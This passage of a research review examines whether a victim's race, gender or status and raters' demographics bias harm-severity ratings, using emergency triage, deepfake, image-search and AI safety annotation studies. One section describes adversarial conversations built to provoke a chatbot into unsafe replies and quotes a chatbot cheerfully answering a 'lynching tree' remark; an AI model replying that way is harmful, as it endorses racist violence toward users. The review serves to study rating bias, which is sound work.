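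Undertriage and overtriage were both more common for Black patients. This suggests that nurses judged Black patients less accurately, as participants did in Lloyd's studies of real and faked pain. If nurses had only taken Black patients' illnesses less seriously, overtriage should have been less common. But the difference was larger for undertriage, so nurses may also have underrated the severity of Black patients' illnesses on average.

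### Race, language and the type of complaint

In *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage*, Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) compared the triage levels assigned in 249,829 visits to seven emergency departments in the northeastern US by patients with one of five common symptoms. For chest pain, the average level was 2.55 for white patients, 2.62 for Black patients and 2.68 for Hispanic patients.

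The handbook warns against averaging ESI levels, because the step from 2 to 3 may not be the same size as the step from 4 to 5. But almost all patients in this study got a 2 or a 3, so the 0.13 gap between Hispanic and white patients means that about 13 more Hispanic patients in every 100 got a 3 instead of a 2. Hospitals give level 2 patients priority for beds, so this could make a large difference to how long someone with a heart problem waits.

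Patients whose main language was not English also got less urgent levels for chest pain, abdominal pain and nausea. Joseph and colleagues suggest that nurses with little time may shorten the interview or use an untrained interpreter, and so miss important details. Language could then explain part of the gap for Hispanic patients, since English was the main language of only about half of them.

Data from the Veterans Affairs (VA) health system fit this explanation. *Ethnic Disparities in Emergency Severity Index Scores* (Vigil, Alcock and colleagues, 2015) covers 359,642 visits by veterans, who all knew enough English to have served. After adjustment, Hispanic men's levels were only 0.01 less urgent than white men's, and Hispanic and white women's levels did not differ significantly. Black men's levels were 0.08 less urgent than white men's, and Black women's were 0.03 less urgent than white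 women's.

Vigil and colleagues also found that differences between nurses accounted for 21% of the variation in levels, while patients' demographic characteristics and vital signs accounted for 13%. This rater effect was much larger than the racial gap. Some of it may reflect differences between hospitals, because the main model had no separate term for them. The nurses' age, gender and experience did not predict the levels they gave. The data did not include the nurses' race, so the study could not test for a match effect.

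*Racial Differences in Triage for Emergency Department Patients with Subjective Chief Complaints* (Peitzman, Carreras Tartak and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the racial gap in triage depends on how much a nurse must rely on the patient's own account. The study used 297,355 visits to one urban hospital, which at the time had its own triage guidelines instead of the ESI. Nurses there sent patients to areas for high, medium or low urgency.

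Overall, Black patients' odds of going to the high-urgency area were 24% lower than those of similar white patients, and Hispanic patients' were 13% lower. The gaps appeared for chest pain, shortness of breath and pain in general, which patients have to describe. There was no significant gap for fever or low blood pressure, which nurses can measure, or for confusion, which other people can observe. Every patient who arrived with a stroke alert or a certain type of heart attack went to the high-urgency area, because a protocol required it.

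One would expect this pattern if bias enters through discretion. But the estimates for low blood pressure and confusion are too uncertain to rule out a gap as large as the one for chest pain.

### Whether bias explains the gaps

Two patients with chest pain may not be equally ill. Chest pain is more likely to be an emergency in an older person, and in Joseph and colleagues' 2023 study, the median age was 56 for white patients and 35 for Hispanic patients. Among patients who had fallen, the gap between Hispanic and white patients was 0.23 for all adults but 0.11 for those under 50. The gap for chest pain shrank less, from 0.13 to 0.10. Age therefore explains some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

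Sax and colleagues adjusted for many more factors. Black patients' risk of undertriage was about 45% higher than white patients' in the raw counts and 18% higher after adjustment, so the measured factors account for more than half of the gap. Factors they could not measure, such as how distressed a patient looked, might explain some of the rest.

Rates of undertriage varied threefold between the hospitals in Sax and colleagues' study, so a racial gap could arise just because Black patients live near hospitals that triage badly. Sax and colleagues adjusted for the hospital, and Peitzman and colleagues avoided the problem by studying only one, but Joseph and colleagues compared averages across all seven departments without adjusting for differences between them.

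Crowding could have a similar effect if Black patients tend to arrive when departments are busier and nurses feel pressure to give less urgent ratings. In *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department*, Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues (2026) studied children with mental health or behavioural symptoms at 15 emergency departments. After they adjusted for the hospital and how busy it was, undertriage was still more likely for Black and Hispanic children than for white children, and for those who preferred Spanish to English.

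A harder problem is that later care is itself a product of human judgment. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white patients all need a critical drug, and nurses wrongly give level 3 to 40 of the Black patients and 30 of the white ones. If doctors then give the drug to all 30 of those white patients but to only 30 of the 40 Black patients, the records will show 30 cases of undertriage in each group. The ten Black patients who never got the drug would seem to have had the right level all along. (These numbers are invented.)

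Judging triage levels by the care patients later received leads to opposite conclusions in two studies by Joseph's group. Both found that Black and Hispanic patients were given less urgent levels, and both measured later care in the units that US doctors use to bill for effort and complexity. *Association of Race and Ethnicity With Triage Emergency Severity Index Scores* (Joseph, Landry and colleagues, 2022) covered one hospital, where Black patients with chest pain received less care than white patients (3.35 units against 3.56). In the 2023 study they received more (4.32 against 3.55). By this measure, the less urgent levels look accurate in the first study and mistaken in the second. But doctors in the first study may have shared the nurses' bias, and doctors in the second may have ordered extra tests because of language barriers, not because the patients were sicker.

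Peitzman and colleagues instead looked at patients who ended their visit in the high-urgency area. Black patients in this group had 47% higher odds than white patients of having started in a less urgent area. This is good evidence that nurses had underestimated how urgent their conditions were, because staff later changed the decision. This method would still miss any patient whose condition staff never recognised.

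The results for women are also hard to interpret. Sax and colleagues found less undertriage among women than men. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to predict the urgency levels that nurses at a French hospital had recorded, then changed only the patient's sex in each record. The model was 1.1 percentage points more likely to give the female version a less urgent level than the male version. When the test was repeated on American data, the gap was 2.2 points. If doctors do less for women than for equally ill men, Sax and colleagues' method would undercount undertriage among women, which might explain the conflict. But the effect in the model is tiny, and a model trained on nurses' records may not rate patients exactly as the nurses do.

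*Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities* (2026) reports an experiment in which 191 emergency nurses each watched four video cases. White, Black and Hispanic actors played the patient in different versions of the same case, and each nurse saw one randomly chosen version. The correct triage levels came from the ESI handbook, so they did not depend on what doctors later did.

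Nurses undertriaged 18% of cases played by white actors, 22% of those played by Black actors and 24% of those played by Hispanic actors. After adjustment, the odds of undertriage were 68% higher for Hispanic actors than for white actors, which was barely statistically significant, and 53% higher for Black actors, which was not significant. Only 24% of the invited nurses took part, and the actors may have differed in how convincingly they played a sick person.

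Bias therefore likely causes part of the gap for Black patients, though how much is unclear. The gap appears in several hospital systems and remains after various adjustments. The evidence for Hispanic patients is less consistent, and language may matter as much as ethnicity.

### What carries over to AI harms

Rating an AI harm usually requires at least as much discretion as the second step of the ESI. A rater using PKU-SafeRLHF's levels has to decide whether the damage to someone is slight or noticeable, and has no measurement like blood pressure to help judge a fake nude. If Peitzman and colleagues are right about where the racial gap arises, ratings are most open to bias for harms that raters know only through a victim's account, such as distress.

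A more specific rule can reduce raters' discretion. The ESI handbook lists surviving a sexual assault as an example of a high-risk situation, so a nurse can assign level 2 without guessing how upset the patient is. A scale for AI harms could put every sexual deepfake of a real person at the same level.

Such rules can put most patients at the same level, which makes the level little help in choosing whom to treat first. The handbook puts suicidal or violent patients at level 2, and 83.5% of the children's visits in Hoffmann and colleagues' study got that level. Hoffmann and colleagues classed 57% of the visits as overtriage, but their definition exaggerates the problem, because a suicidal child with normal vital signs and little pain can count as overtriaged even though the nurse followed the handbook.

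Training does not seem to remove bias either. The gaps appear among working triage nurses, and Joseph and colleagues note little evidence that training staff about implicit bias improves their decisions. The target effect may therefore persist when AI developers replace crowdworkers with experts. It might still be smaller among experts, but none of these studies tested this by comparing trained nurses with untrained people.

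Triage researchers have records of what happened to patients after triage, but similar records will rarely be available for AI harms. Many of the prompts and outputs in safety datasets never reach a victim. When a harm is real, as with the fake nudes on X, nobody routinely records how each woman is doing six months later. A platform may have records of how quickly it removed the images, but these have the same flaw as records of medical care. If moderators took a poor woman's complaint less seriously, their slow response would make a low severity rating look correct.

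Experiments that change only the target don't need such a record. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in language models that perform triage, notes that these experiments also avoid relying on the triage levels nurses assign, which contain gender bias.

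## Experiments that change the victim of an AI harm

A few experiments change the victim of an AI harm, as the Jordan studies did with everyday misfortunes. Most concern sexual deepfakes, which are AI-made images or videos that show a person naked or having sex, created without that person's consent. Others concern mistakes in image search and algorithms that put one group at a disadvantage, though not all of these measured perceived harm.

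### Six fake nudes

In *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*, Eaton, Scott and colleagues (2025) showed 1,925 adults in the US, the UK and Australia one nude image each. The six images showed one woman and one man from each of three racial groups (Black, East Asian and white). A graphic designer made them with AI, so none showed a real person. The three women had the same body except for skin tone, as did the three men, but all the faces differed. Participants had to imagine that someone had downloaded a clothed photo from the pictured person's social media page, used an app to "undress" it, and shared the result on the same platform.

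They then responded, on a scale from 1 to 5, to three statements about creating the image: that it could seriously hurt the person, that the person may feel sexually violated, and that the person may benefit from it (reverse-scored). They also responded to three matching statements about sharing the image. The average of each set is a severity rating.

The last column of the table shows each gap divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. For female and male victims, for example, this is (4.17 − 4.04) / 0.745 ≈ 0.17.

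| Comparison | Average harm ratings | Gap | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female and male victims, creation | 4.17 and 4.04 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Female and male victims, sharing | 4.22 and 4.07 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| White and Black victims, creation | 4.12 and 4.08 | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.05 |
| White and Black victims, sharing | 4.18 and 4.11 | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.09 |
| White and Black women, US participants, creation | 4.11 and 3.78 | 0.33 | about 0.4 |
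| Female and male participants, creation | 4.23 and 3.98 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| UK and US participants, creation | 4.17 and 3.96 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

Participants expected slightly more harm to women than to men. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of harm to a woman would be higher than one of harm to a man about 55% of the time. Eaton and colleagues report that the victim's gender explains 2% of the variation in harm ratings, but their test statistics imply less than 1%.

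The raters' own demographics had larger effects. Men gave lower harm ratings than women, and Americans gave lower ratings than British or Australian participants. Men's ratings were lower whether the victim was male or female, so there was no sign that sharing the victim's gender affected ratings.

The victim's gender did not significantly affect how much responsibility participants assigned to the perpetrator, with averages of 4.36 for female victims and 4.33 for male victims. This measure included the statement that it was wrong to create the image, which moral typecasting would predict people judge more harshly when the victim is a woman. A severity scale might therefore show no gender gap if raters were asked how wrong an act was instead of how much it hurt someone.

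### Black women in the American sample

The victim's race had no significant effect across the whole sample. About 640 people rated victims of each race, so the study would probably have detected a racial gap somewhat larger than the gender gap.

American participants, however, expected creating the image to harm the Black woman (3.78) less than the East Asian woman (4.05) or the white woman (4.11). Eaton and colleagues found no significant gap among British or Australian participants, for male victims, or for sharing the image.

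The American result is compatible with the lack of an overall effect, because Americans who rated a woman made up less than a fifth of the sample. If the gap were 0.33 among them and zero among everyone else, the average would be about 0.06, close to the 0.04 in the table. A company that pooled ratings from several countries could miss such a bias.

The American gap would be about 8 points on a scale from 0 to 100, similar to the thick skin bias in Cheek and Shafir's national sample. But only about 115 Americans rated each woman, so the true gap could plausibly be from 0.2 to 0.7 standard deviations. Eaton and colleagues don't report the spread of ratings for each woman, so these figures use the spread of all the American ratings.

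A flaw in the images is unlikely to explain the gap, because British and Australian participants saw the same ones. A simple preference for one's own race doesn't explain it well either, because most participants were white, yet the Americans rated the harm to the East Asian woman almost as high as the harm to the white woman.

Eaton and colleagues predicted the gap from a stereotype of Black women as promiscuous, which dates back to slavery. A belief that Black women are tougher could also explain the gap. The study measured neither belief, so it can't show which, if either, caused it.

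### How solid these gaps are

The harm scale is not very reliable. Its Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely people's answers to related questions go together, was 0.61 for creation and 0.63 for sharing, while researchers usually want at least 0.7. If alpha is low because of random noise in people's answers, the standardised gaps look too small. Dividing by the square root of alpha, the usual correction, would raise the gender gap for creation from 0.17 to 0.22 and the gap between white and Black women from about 0.43 to 0.55.

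The three statements may also measure different things. Someone who believes the stereotype about Black women might agree that the woman in the image "may benefit" from it, without thinking she would suffer less if hurt. Separate results for each statement would help settle this, but Eaton and colleagues report only the averages.

Most ratings were also near the top of the scale, which could hide part of a gap between victims. The wording adds to this problem because it's easy to agree that a fake nude "could" seriously hurt almost anyone.

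In their main analysis, Eaton and colleagues tested 15 effects on each of six outcomes, for a total of 90 tests. With the usual cut-off of 0.05, about four or five of these would be significant by chance. They used a stricter cut-off of 0.008, and the gender gaps in harm are strong enough to remain significant after a correction for all 90 tests.

The American result is less secure (p = 0.004). Eaton and colleagues registered the prediction in advance, which counts in its favour. But they also predicted that Americans would rate harm from sharing lower for the Black woman, blame her more, and hold the perpetrator less responsible. Counting creation and sharing separately, they made six predictions, and only this one came true. Another study needs to replicate the result before anyone relies on its size.

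Some participants may have guessed that the study was about race and adjusted their answers, although each saw only one image, which makes the purpose harder to guess. Eaton and colleagues suggest that British and Australian participants may have tried harder than Americans to avoid seeming prejudiced. If so, British and Australian participants could also have a racial bias that the study didn't detect, but the data would look the same if they had none.

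The study also doesn't measure how much a deepfake harms people in each group. Eaton and colleagues cite evidence that women sometimes suffer more than men from the abuse of intimate images, though this could be because the images of women differ or spread more widely. They also accept that women may face more stigma. Participants did not know what happened to the person after the image was shared, so those who rated the women's cases higher may have correctly guessed that the consequences would be worse. The gender gap could then reflect a real difference in severity rather than a target effect. It is harder to think of a reason the same image would do less harm to a Black woman.

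### Men and celebrities

Fido, Rao and Harper (2021), in *Celebrity status, sex, and variation in psychopathy predicts judgements*, had already compared reactions to female and male victims of sexual deepfakes, although Eaton and colleagues write that no earlier research had done so. In Fido and colleagues' first study, 290 people in the UK read about Taylor, who is attracted to Ashley but can't start a relationship. Taylor puts Ashley's face on pornographic videos and shares them with friends. Ashley was either a man or a woman, and either a barista or a famous actor and singer.

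Fido and colleagues asked participants three questions about harm, including whether Taylor's actions would make Ashley afraid, and participants answered on a scale from 1 to 7. Their ratings were 0.51 points (about 0.4 standard deviations) higher when Ashley was a woman. This is about twice the gap that Eaton and colleagues found, although the margin of error is wide enough that the two results may be consistent. Fido and colleagues' scale was also more reliable (alpha was 0.91), which could account for a little of the difference.

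Another possible reason is that Taylor's sex seems to have changed along with Ashley's. Participants would then have compared a man who victimises a woman with a woman who victimises a man. If they found a male perpetrator more frightening, the gap would depend partly on the perpetrator's sex. Eaton and colleagues avoided this problem by not specifying the perpetrator's gender.

Participants also expected less harm when Ashley was a celebrity. This difference came almost entirely from the men, who rated the harm to a celebrity 0.82 points lower than the harm to a barista. Women's ratings differed by only 0.15 points, which was not significant. A panel's rating of a deepfake of a famous person could therefore depend on how many of the panel's members are men.

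In a second study, 364 people each read six scenarios in which they themselves made the video. The victim was a celebrity, a friend or a stranger, and the participant either kept the video or shared it. The table shows the average harm ratings, again out of 7.

| Victim | Video kept private | Video shared |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrity | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Friend | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| Stranger | 5.1 | 6.0 |

On average, participants thought that a celebrity whose video other people saw would suffer less than a friend or stranger whose video stayed private. The second study can't show whether the victim's sex mattered, because people attracted to women read about female victims and people attracted to men read about male victims. Any difference in ratings could therefore come from differences between the two groups of raters.

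Fame shows how much a rating can depend on the victim's social position, though it isn't a demographic trait. It also complicates the thick skin bias, since celebrities are usually rich but participants expected them to suffer less. Fido and colleagues suggest that participants may see abuse as part of being famous, or think that celebrities bring it on themselves. The first explanation resembles the belief that poor people have adapted to hardship.

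The scenarios differed in other ways too. The friend scenario described ten years of friendship and a drunken kiss, so participants may have been rating a betrayal as well as a deepfake. The consequences may also differ, since a celebrity can pay lawyers but may have the fake video seen by far more people.

### The person whose body appears

A deepfake video usually has two victims, the person whose face appears in it and the person whose body does. The second is often a sex worker who appeared in the original video. *Judgements of Deepfake Sexual Abuse Victims Differ* reports an experiment in which 321 people read about one or the other. They expected less harm to the person whose body appeared and blamed that person more. The difference was larger when the description called the victim a sex worker.

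Part of this is a difference in the event. Viewers can recognise a face more easily than a body, so the person whose face appears has more reason to fear for their reputation. The sex-worker label comes closer to changing only the victim. Participants who saw sex work as "a choice" or as "deviant" expected less harm, and so did men and older people. Participants might still have inferred different consequences from the label, for example if they assumed that a sex worker had less reputation to lose.

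Participants expected different amounts of harm depending on the victim's identity, but they rated the act as equally criminal in every version. In Eaton and colleagues' study, the victim's gender likewise affected ratings of the harm but not judgments of the act. In Fido and colleagues' first study, however, participants also saw the deepfake as more criminal when the victim was a woman.

### When an image search gets it wrong

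Photo apps that label objects in pictures sometimes detect objects that aren't there. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) asked whether such a mistake seems worse when it fits a stereotype, such as when an app wrongly detects an oven in photos of women rather than men.

In one study, 100 people rated how harmful they personally found AI errors on photos, from 0 to 9. Women rated errors that fit a gender stereotype 0.73 points higher than the same kinds of error on photos of the other gender. Men's ratings showed no significant difference. Some of the stereotypes were about men, such as a wrongly detected necktie, so the women's result doesn't mean that they simply rated errors about women higher.

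A second study asked 300 people how upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed they felt about errors involving 40 stereotypical objects. Overall, it made no difference whether an error fit the stereotype or went against it, but this average again combined opposite reactions, with women more bothered by errors that fit a stereotype and men by errors that went against one. For things people wear, however, participants found it more harmful when an app detected an item such as lipstick or a skirt on a man than on a woman, and this difference was greater among men.

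Whether a mistake seems worse with a female or a male target therefore depends on the mistake and on who is rating it. A developer who measured the effect of the target's gender for one label and applied the same correction to all the others would make some ratings less accurate.

These ratings describe how participants felt, not how much they thought the person in the photo would suffer. The DIVE question about how harmful raters themselves found an image is similar. Wang and colleagues also looked for effects beyond people's feelings by showing 600 people a page of search results with errors, then measuring their beliefs about women and men, their attitudes, and how they labelled new images. Errors that fit a stereotype made no significant difference. This doesn't prove the errors are harmless, since such effects may take years of repeated exposure, but harm ratings and measured effects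 can clearly differ.

Wang and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't always take harm ratings at face value. If men object to lipstick on a man because they are prejudiced against transgender people or feel it threatens their masculinity, developers should give those objections less weight.

### Algorithms that put one group at a disadvantage

In experiments on hiring, lending and bail algorithms, participants usually judge whether a decision is fair rather than how much harm it does. The results still show whether people object more to the same treatment when it happens to one group than to another.

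Kim, Lee and Oh (2024), in *Questioning Artificial Intelligence*, asked 604 Americans to think of a friend of another race who was otherwise similar to them. Half of the participants then read nine scenarios in which an automated system treated them worse than the friend, for example by charging them a higher interest rate. The other half read versions in which the system treated the friend worse. All participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the outcome was problematic and questionable. The averages below come from the study's regression results.

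| Participants | System disadvantages the participant | System disadvantages the friend |
|---|---|---|
| People of colour | 5.36 | 4.89 |
| White people | 4.69 | 5.37 |

All the white participants chose a friend of colour, and most participants of colour chose a white friend. Both groups therefore objected more when the person who lost out was a person of colour, even though their reactions seem opposite. This looks like a target effect, because a match effect would have made white participants object more when the system disadvantaged them.

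Self-interest may also have played a part, because participants of colour who chose a friend of another non-white race also objected more on their own behalf. The scenarios gave no reason why the system treated one person worse. White participants thought such outcomes were less likely to happen to them than to their friend. They may have been judging different events, interpreting a high interest rate for a friend of colour as racism and the same rate for themselves as bad luck.

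In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments, one about hiring and one about bail, with 1,193 Americans in total. Some participants were told outright that an algorithm favoured historically marginalised groups over equally qualified people, or over defendants with similar charges and records. Others were told that it favoured historically privileged groups, or that it treated everyone equally.

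In the hiring experiment, participants judged the algorithm more harshly when it favoured privileged groups than when it favoured marginalised ones. In the bail experiment, they judged both kinds of bias about equally. But participants who weren't white thought more highly of a bail algorithm that favoured marginalised groups than white participants did.

That difference resembles a match effect, though Lima and colleagues left participants to decide for themselves who was marginalised. When asked, about 82% mentioned racial minorities and 16% people on low incomes. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to name several of these groups, which fits Kurt Gray's account of political differences in whom people see as vulnerable. Two people who read the same words could therefore have had different victims in mind. Some participants also read two paragraphs about past and present discrimination,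 which did not significantly change their judgments.

Participants took harms to disadvantaged groups more seriously on these questions than in the research on expected suffering. People tend to think that hardship makes a person harder to hurt, but many also think it makes further mistreatment less fair. If so, ratings of how much a victim will suffer could understate harms to a poor or Black person, while ratings of how unjust the same harms are could be higher. Raters told only to rate "severity" could each judge either suffering or injustice.

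An experiment can vary how biased an algorithm is without varying which group it harms. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) compared an algorithm that made equal errors across races with one that made errors on 0.7% of white people but about 6% of Asian and Hispanic people. Neither version made most of its errors on white people, so the experiment can't show whether participants would have minded that less.

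### Self-driving cars, chatbots and medical AI

Studies of self-driving cars often ask participants whose lives a car should protect, most famously in the Moral Machine experiment (2018). Choosing whom to save differs from rating how bad a death is, since someone might save a child over an adult and still give both deaths the highest severity rating.

Other experiments on car crashes are less closely related to severity ratings. Bauer (2025), in *Teaching Experimental Philosophy to Beginners (Part 2)*, presents a student project with 420 German participants. 70% held the car or its driver morally responsible when the car hit and killed a pedestrian, compared with 34% when it swerved into a wall and killed the driver. The project varied the victim's role in the crash, not their demographic group, and a driver who dies may also have caused the crash. *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous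 vehicles?* (2020) asked 396 people to assign blame after collisions with pedestrians, and varied how automated the car was and how bad the outcome was.

*Perceiving justice in the AI city* showed traffic scenes, with and without self-driving cars, to 1,272 participants in 22 cities. The people in the scenes differed by gender, race, income and other characteristics. The study measured where participants looked and how just they found AI-based transport, but participants did not rate how bad it would be if a car hit one of the people in the scenes.

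None of these experiments asked people to rate harm from a chatbot or a medical AI. They offer little guidance on whether raters would judge a case as less severe for a poor or Black victim when a chatbot encourages a user to self-harm or a diagnostic system misses a tumour. For medical AI, the closest evidence is still the research on pain and triage.

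## Who is rating: annotators and red-teamers

In Eaton and colleagues' deepfake study, the rater's gender affected harm ratings about twice as much as the victim's did. Differences between raters matter to AI developers because a fairly small number of red-teamers and annotators (people who label prompts and outputs) decide which harms a company knows about. Most of the evidence on these raters is direct, because they were judging AI outputs. It mainly concerns rater effects and match effects, and almost none isolates a target effect.

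### Telling the effects apart

Suppose an image model makes two degrading pictures, one of a woman and one of a man, and both women and men rate them. These average ratings, out of 100, are invented.

| Raters | Picture of the woman | Picture of the man |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 60 | 50 |
| Men | 52 | 48 |

Women rate the picture of the woman 8 points higher than men do. They may be stricter in general (a rater effect), or they may react more strongly because the target is a woman (a match effect). The picture of the man helps to separate the two, because any match effect now raises the men's ratings instead. If the match effect is equally large for both groups, then

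difference in rater effects + match effect = 8

difference in rater effects − match effect = 2

so women are 5 points stricter than men overall, and sharing the target's gender adds 3 points. A study that compared women with men only on harms to women would find the 8 points but could not divide them up.

Averaged over all raters, the picture of the woman scores 56 and the picture of the man 49. The 7-point difference might be a target effect, but the picture of the woman might also just be worse, and adding raters would not show which.

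### Gaps between groups of raters

In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) studied 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They had 252 raters in the US and India, and at least 60 rated each conversation. In one conversation, the user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promised to wait until the user came back. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters.

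Across all the conversations, however, race alone made little clear difference. Gaps appeared when Homan and colleagues looked at race and gender together. South Asian women were more likely than white raters to report a problem, while East Asian women were less likely.

Some groups' ratings also rose more sharply with the severity of the conversation. Homan and colleagues estimated that an Indigenous woman had a 20% chance of calling a conversation unsafe if experts had graded it benign, and 53% if they had graded it extreme. For a white woman, the chance rose by only 11 percentage points. There were just 10 Indigenous raters, so these estimates are uncertain. But if the pattern is real, a developer could not correct for it by shifting all of a group's ratings by the same amount.

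Rastogi and colleagues designed DIVE to measure such differences more evenly. They recruited 23 to 25 people for each of 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnic groups. The table shows the probability that a rating from the first group is higher than one from the second, where 0.5 means no difference.

| Comparison | Harm to the rater | Harm to others |
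|---|---|---|
| Women above men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black raters above white raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Generation Z above Generation X | 0.503 | 0.502 |

*Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) reports the same raters' average scores on a scale from 0 to 4. For harm to themselves, Black raters averaged 1.09 and white raters 0.70, a gap of about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. For harm to others, the averages were 1.23 and 1.04, a gap of about 5 points. The gap between women and men was also smaller for harm to others, at about 2 points compared with about 5 for harm to themselves.

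A developer could therefore reduce these rater effects by asking raters how harmful other people would find an image. But raters would then have to guess how others feel, and false beliefs such as the thick skin bias could influence their guesses.

Rastogi and colleagues also estimated how often the choice of raters would change an image's label. They repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, then counted the images that one panel would usually flag as unsafe and the other would usually pass. Among 450 images involving bias, South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 that panels of the other raters passed. White panels passed 17 that non-white panels flagged. Each of these counts is about 4% to 6% of the images. The share would probably be smaller in an ordinary dataset, because DIVE contains so many borderline cases.

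In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues recorded the demographics, values and online experiences of 100 raters. These traits explained only about 2% of the variance in harm ratings, while features of the prompts, such as whether they involved crime or harm to a child, explained about 27%. Including combinations of traits, such as political views with experience of online abuse, raised the share explained by traits to about 7%. People who had encountered more toxic behaviour online gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Race did not predict ratings by itself.

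A trait that explains 2% of the variance can still matter. If two groups of equal size differ by d standard deviations, group membership explains a share d² / (d² + 4) of the variance. That is about 2% for d = 0.3, and the gap between women and men in Eaton and colleagues' study was slightly larger than 0.3 standard deviations. The comparison with the 27% explained by prompt features also depends on the choice of prompts. These ranged from benign to clearly harmful, and their features would have explained less if all the prompts had been about equally harmful.

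The 2% covers only the traits that Li and colleagues measured, and people can be strict or lenient for other reasons, as the triage nurses in Vigil and colleagues' data seem to have been. According to *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), earlier research found that raters' individual habits and moral values predict safety labels better than demographics do. Demographics remain a useful stand-in because values are costly to measure, but a small panel balanced by race and gender may still happen to be strict.

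### When the same score means different things

Two groups can have the same average rating but use the scale differently. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) examined how well each group's scores in DIVE follow the severity of the images. They tried two substitutes for severity: the "safe" and "unsafe" labels from raters trained on written guidelines, and the ratings from everyone in DIVE outside the group they were testing.

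They first checked whether images with higher scores were more likely to be unsafe. Suppose the trained raters had labelled as unsafe 20% of the images that a group scored 1 and 20% of those it scored 3 (invented numbers). A developer who relied on the guidelines would then learn nothing from the difference between a 1 and a 3.

They also checked whether a group gave unsafe images higher scores than safe ones. This measure is based on the sum, over all scores s, of

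P(score below s, if the image is safe) × P(score of s, if the image is unsafe),

which is the chance that a random unsafe image gets a higher score than a random safe one. A group can do well on this measure and badly on the other, for example if it gives most safe images a 0 but uses 1 to 4 haphazardly for the rest.

Latinx and East Asian groups did worst at ordering images by severity when judged against the guidelines, although they separated safe images from unsafe ones about as well as other groups did. Black groups did worst on both measures when judged against the rest of the crowd. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd as a whole may miss harms that historically marginalised groups perceive, while the guidelines may cover them. A developer who dropped the least "responsive" raters would therefore remove different people depending on the standard used.

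Black and white raters in DIVE therefore seem to disagree partly about which images are worse, not just about how strict to be.

### When rater and target share a group

Women and non-white raters might give higher scores in DIVE because more of the harmful images show people like them. Wang, Díaz and colleagues tested this explanation by removing 350 sexually explicit or gender-related images from the comparison of women with men, and 200 images related to race or nationality from the comparison of non-white with white raters.

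Women rated harm to others above harm to themselves by a smaller margin than men did, and non-white raters did so by a smaller margin than white raters. Removing the images hardly changed these differences in margin, which went from 0.155 to 0.140 between women and men and from 0.071 to 0.074 between white and non-white raters.

This suggests a general rater effect, but the test was rough. Some of the violent images that remained may have shown women. The test also pooled all non-white raters, so it could not show whether, for example, Black raters reacted more strongly to images of Black people than of East Asian people.

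In *Investigating What Factors Influence Users’ Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination*, Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues (2024) showed 2,179 Americans real image search results that earlier research had identified as biased. Participants rated the harm of bias against several groups on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows odds ratios, where a value above 1 means that members of the marginalised group had higher odds of giving a more severe rating than other participants.

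| Search results | Marginalised gender | Marginalised sexual orientation | Marginalised race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors or doctors, all men | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.9 (not significant) |
| Weddings or couples, all heterosexual | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Babies or CEOs, all white | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.0 (not significant) |

Participants of a marginalised gender, most of them women, gave higher ratings in all three rows. Their odds ratio was almost as high for the all-white results as for the all-male ones, so they seem to give higher ratings in general, rather than mainly when their own group is left out. However, the all-white CEOs were also all men, which may explain part of the similarity. For sexual orientation, there are signs of both patterns. Participants who weren't heterosexual gave higher ratings throughout, but the gap was largest when the results left out couples like them.

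People of colour did not rate the all-white results as more harmful than white people did, and they rated the all-heterosexual results as slightly less harmful. The gap ran the same way before any statistical adjustment. For the all-white results, 63% of people of colour and 66% of white people chose one of the three most harmful ratings. The unadjusted comparison matters because the statistical model also accounted for how often participants had experienced discrimination. People who had experienced more of it gave higher ratings, so adjusting for it could hide an effect of race.

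Kingsley and colleagues speculate that growing awareness of discrimination has made people of all races sensitive to bias. Pooling Black and Asian participants may also matter. In DIVE, East Asian raters' scores for harm to themselves were closer to white raters' scores than to Black raters'. If Kingsley and colleagues' Black participants gave higher ratings and their Asian participants lower ones, pooling them would partly cancel out these differences.

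Research on hate speech covers far more combinations of raters and targets, although the posts come from people, not AI systems. In *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025) analysed about 136,000 labels that 8,472 annotators gave posts from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube. For posts that attacked a given group, they compared the labels from that group's members with everyone else's. The labels differed significantly in 16 of 29 comparisons, using a looser threshold than usual (p < 0.1). Members saw more hate than outsiders in 10 of those 16 comparisons and less in the other 6.

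Most of these differences were mild. Giorgi and colleagues measured the intensity of a difference as

(cases where members saw more hate − cases where they saw less) / (all cases where they disagreed with outsiders).

The difference was usually between −0.25 and 0.25. At 0.25, group members saw more hate in about 63% of the disagreements and less in 37%. The difference was larger for a few groups, including transgender people, seniors and Mormons.

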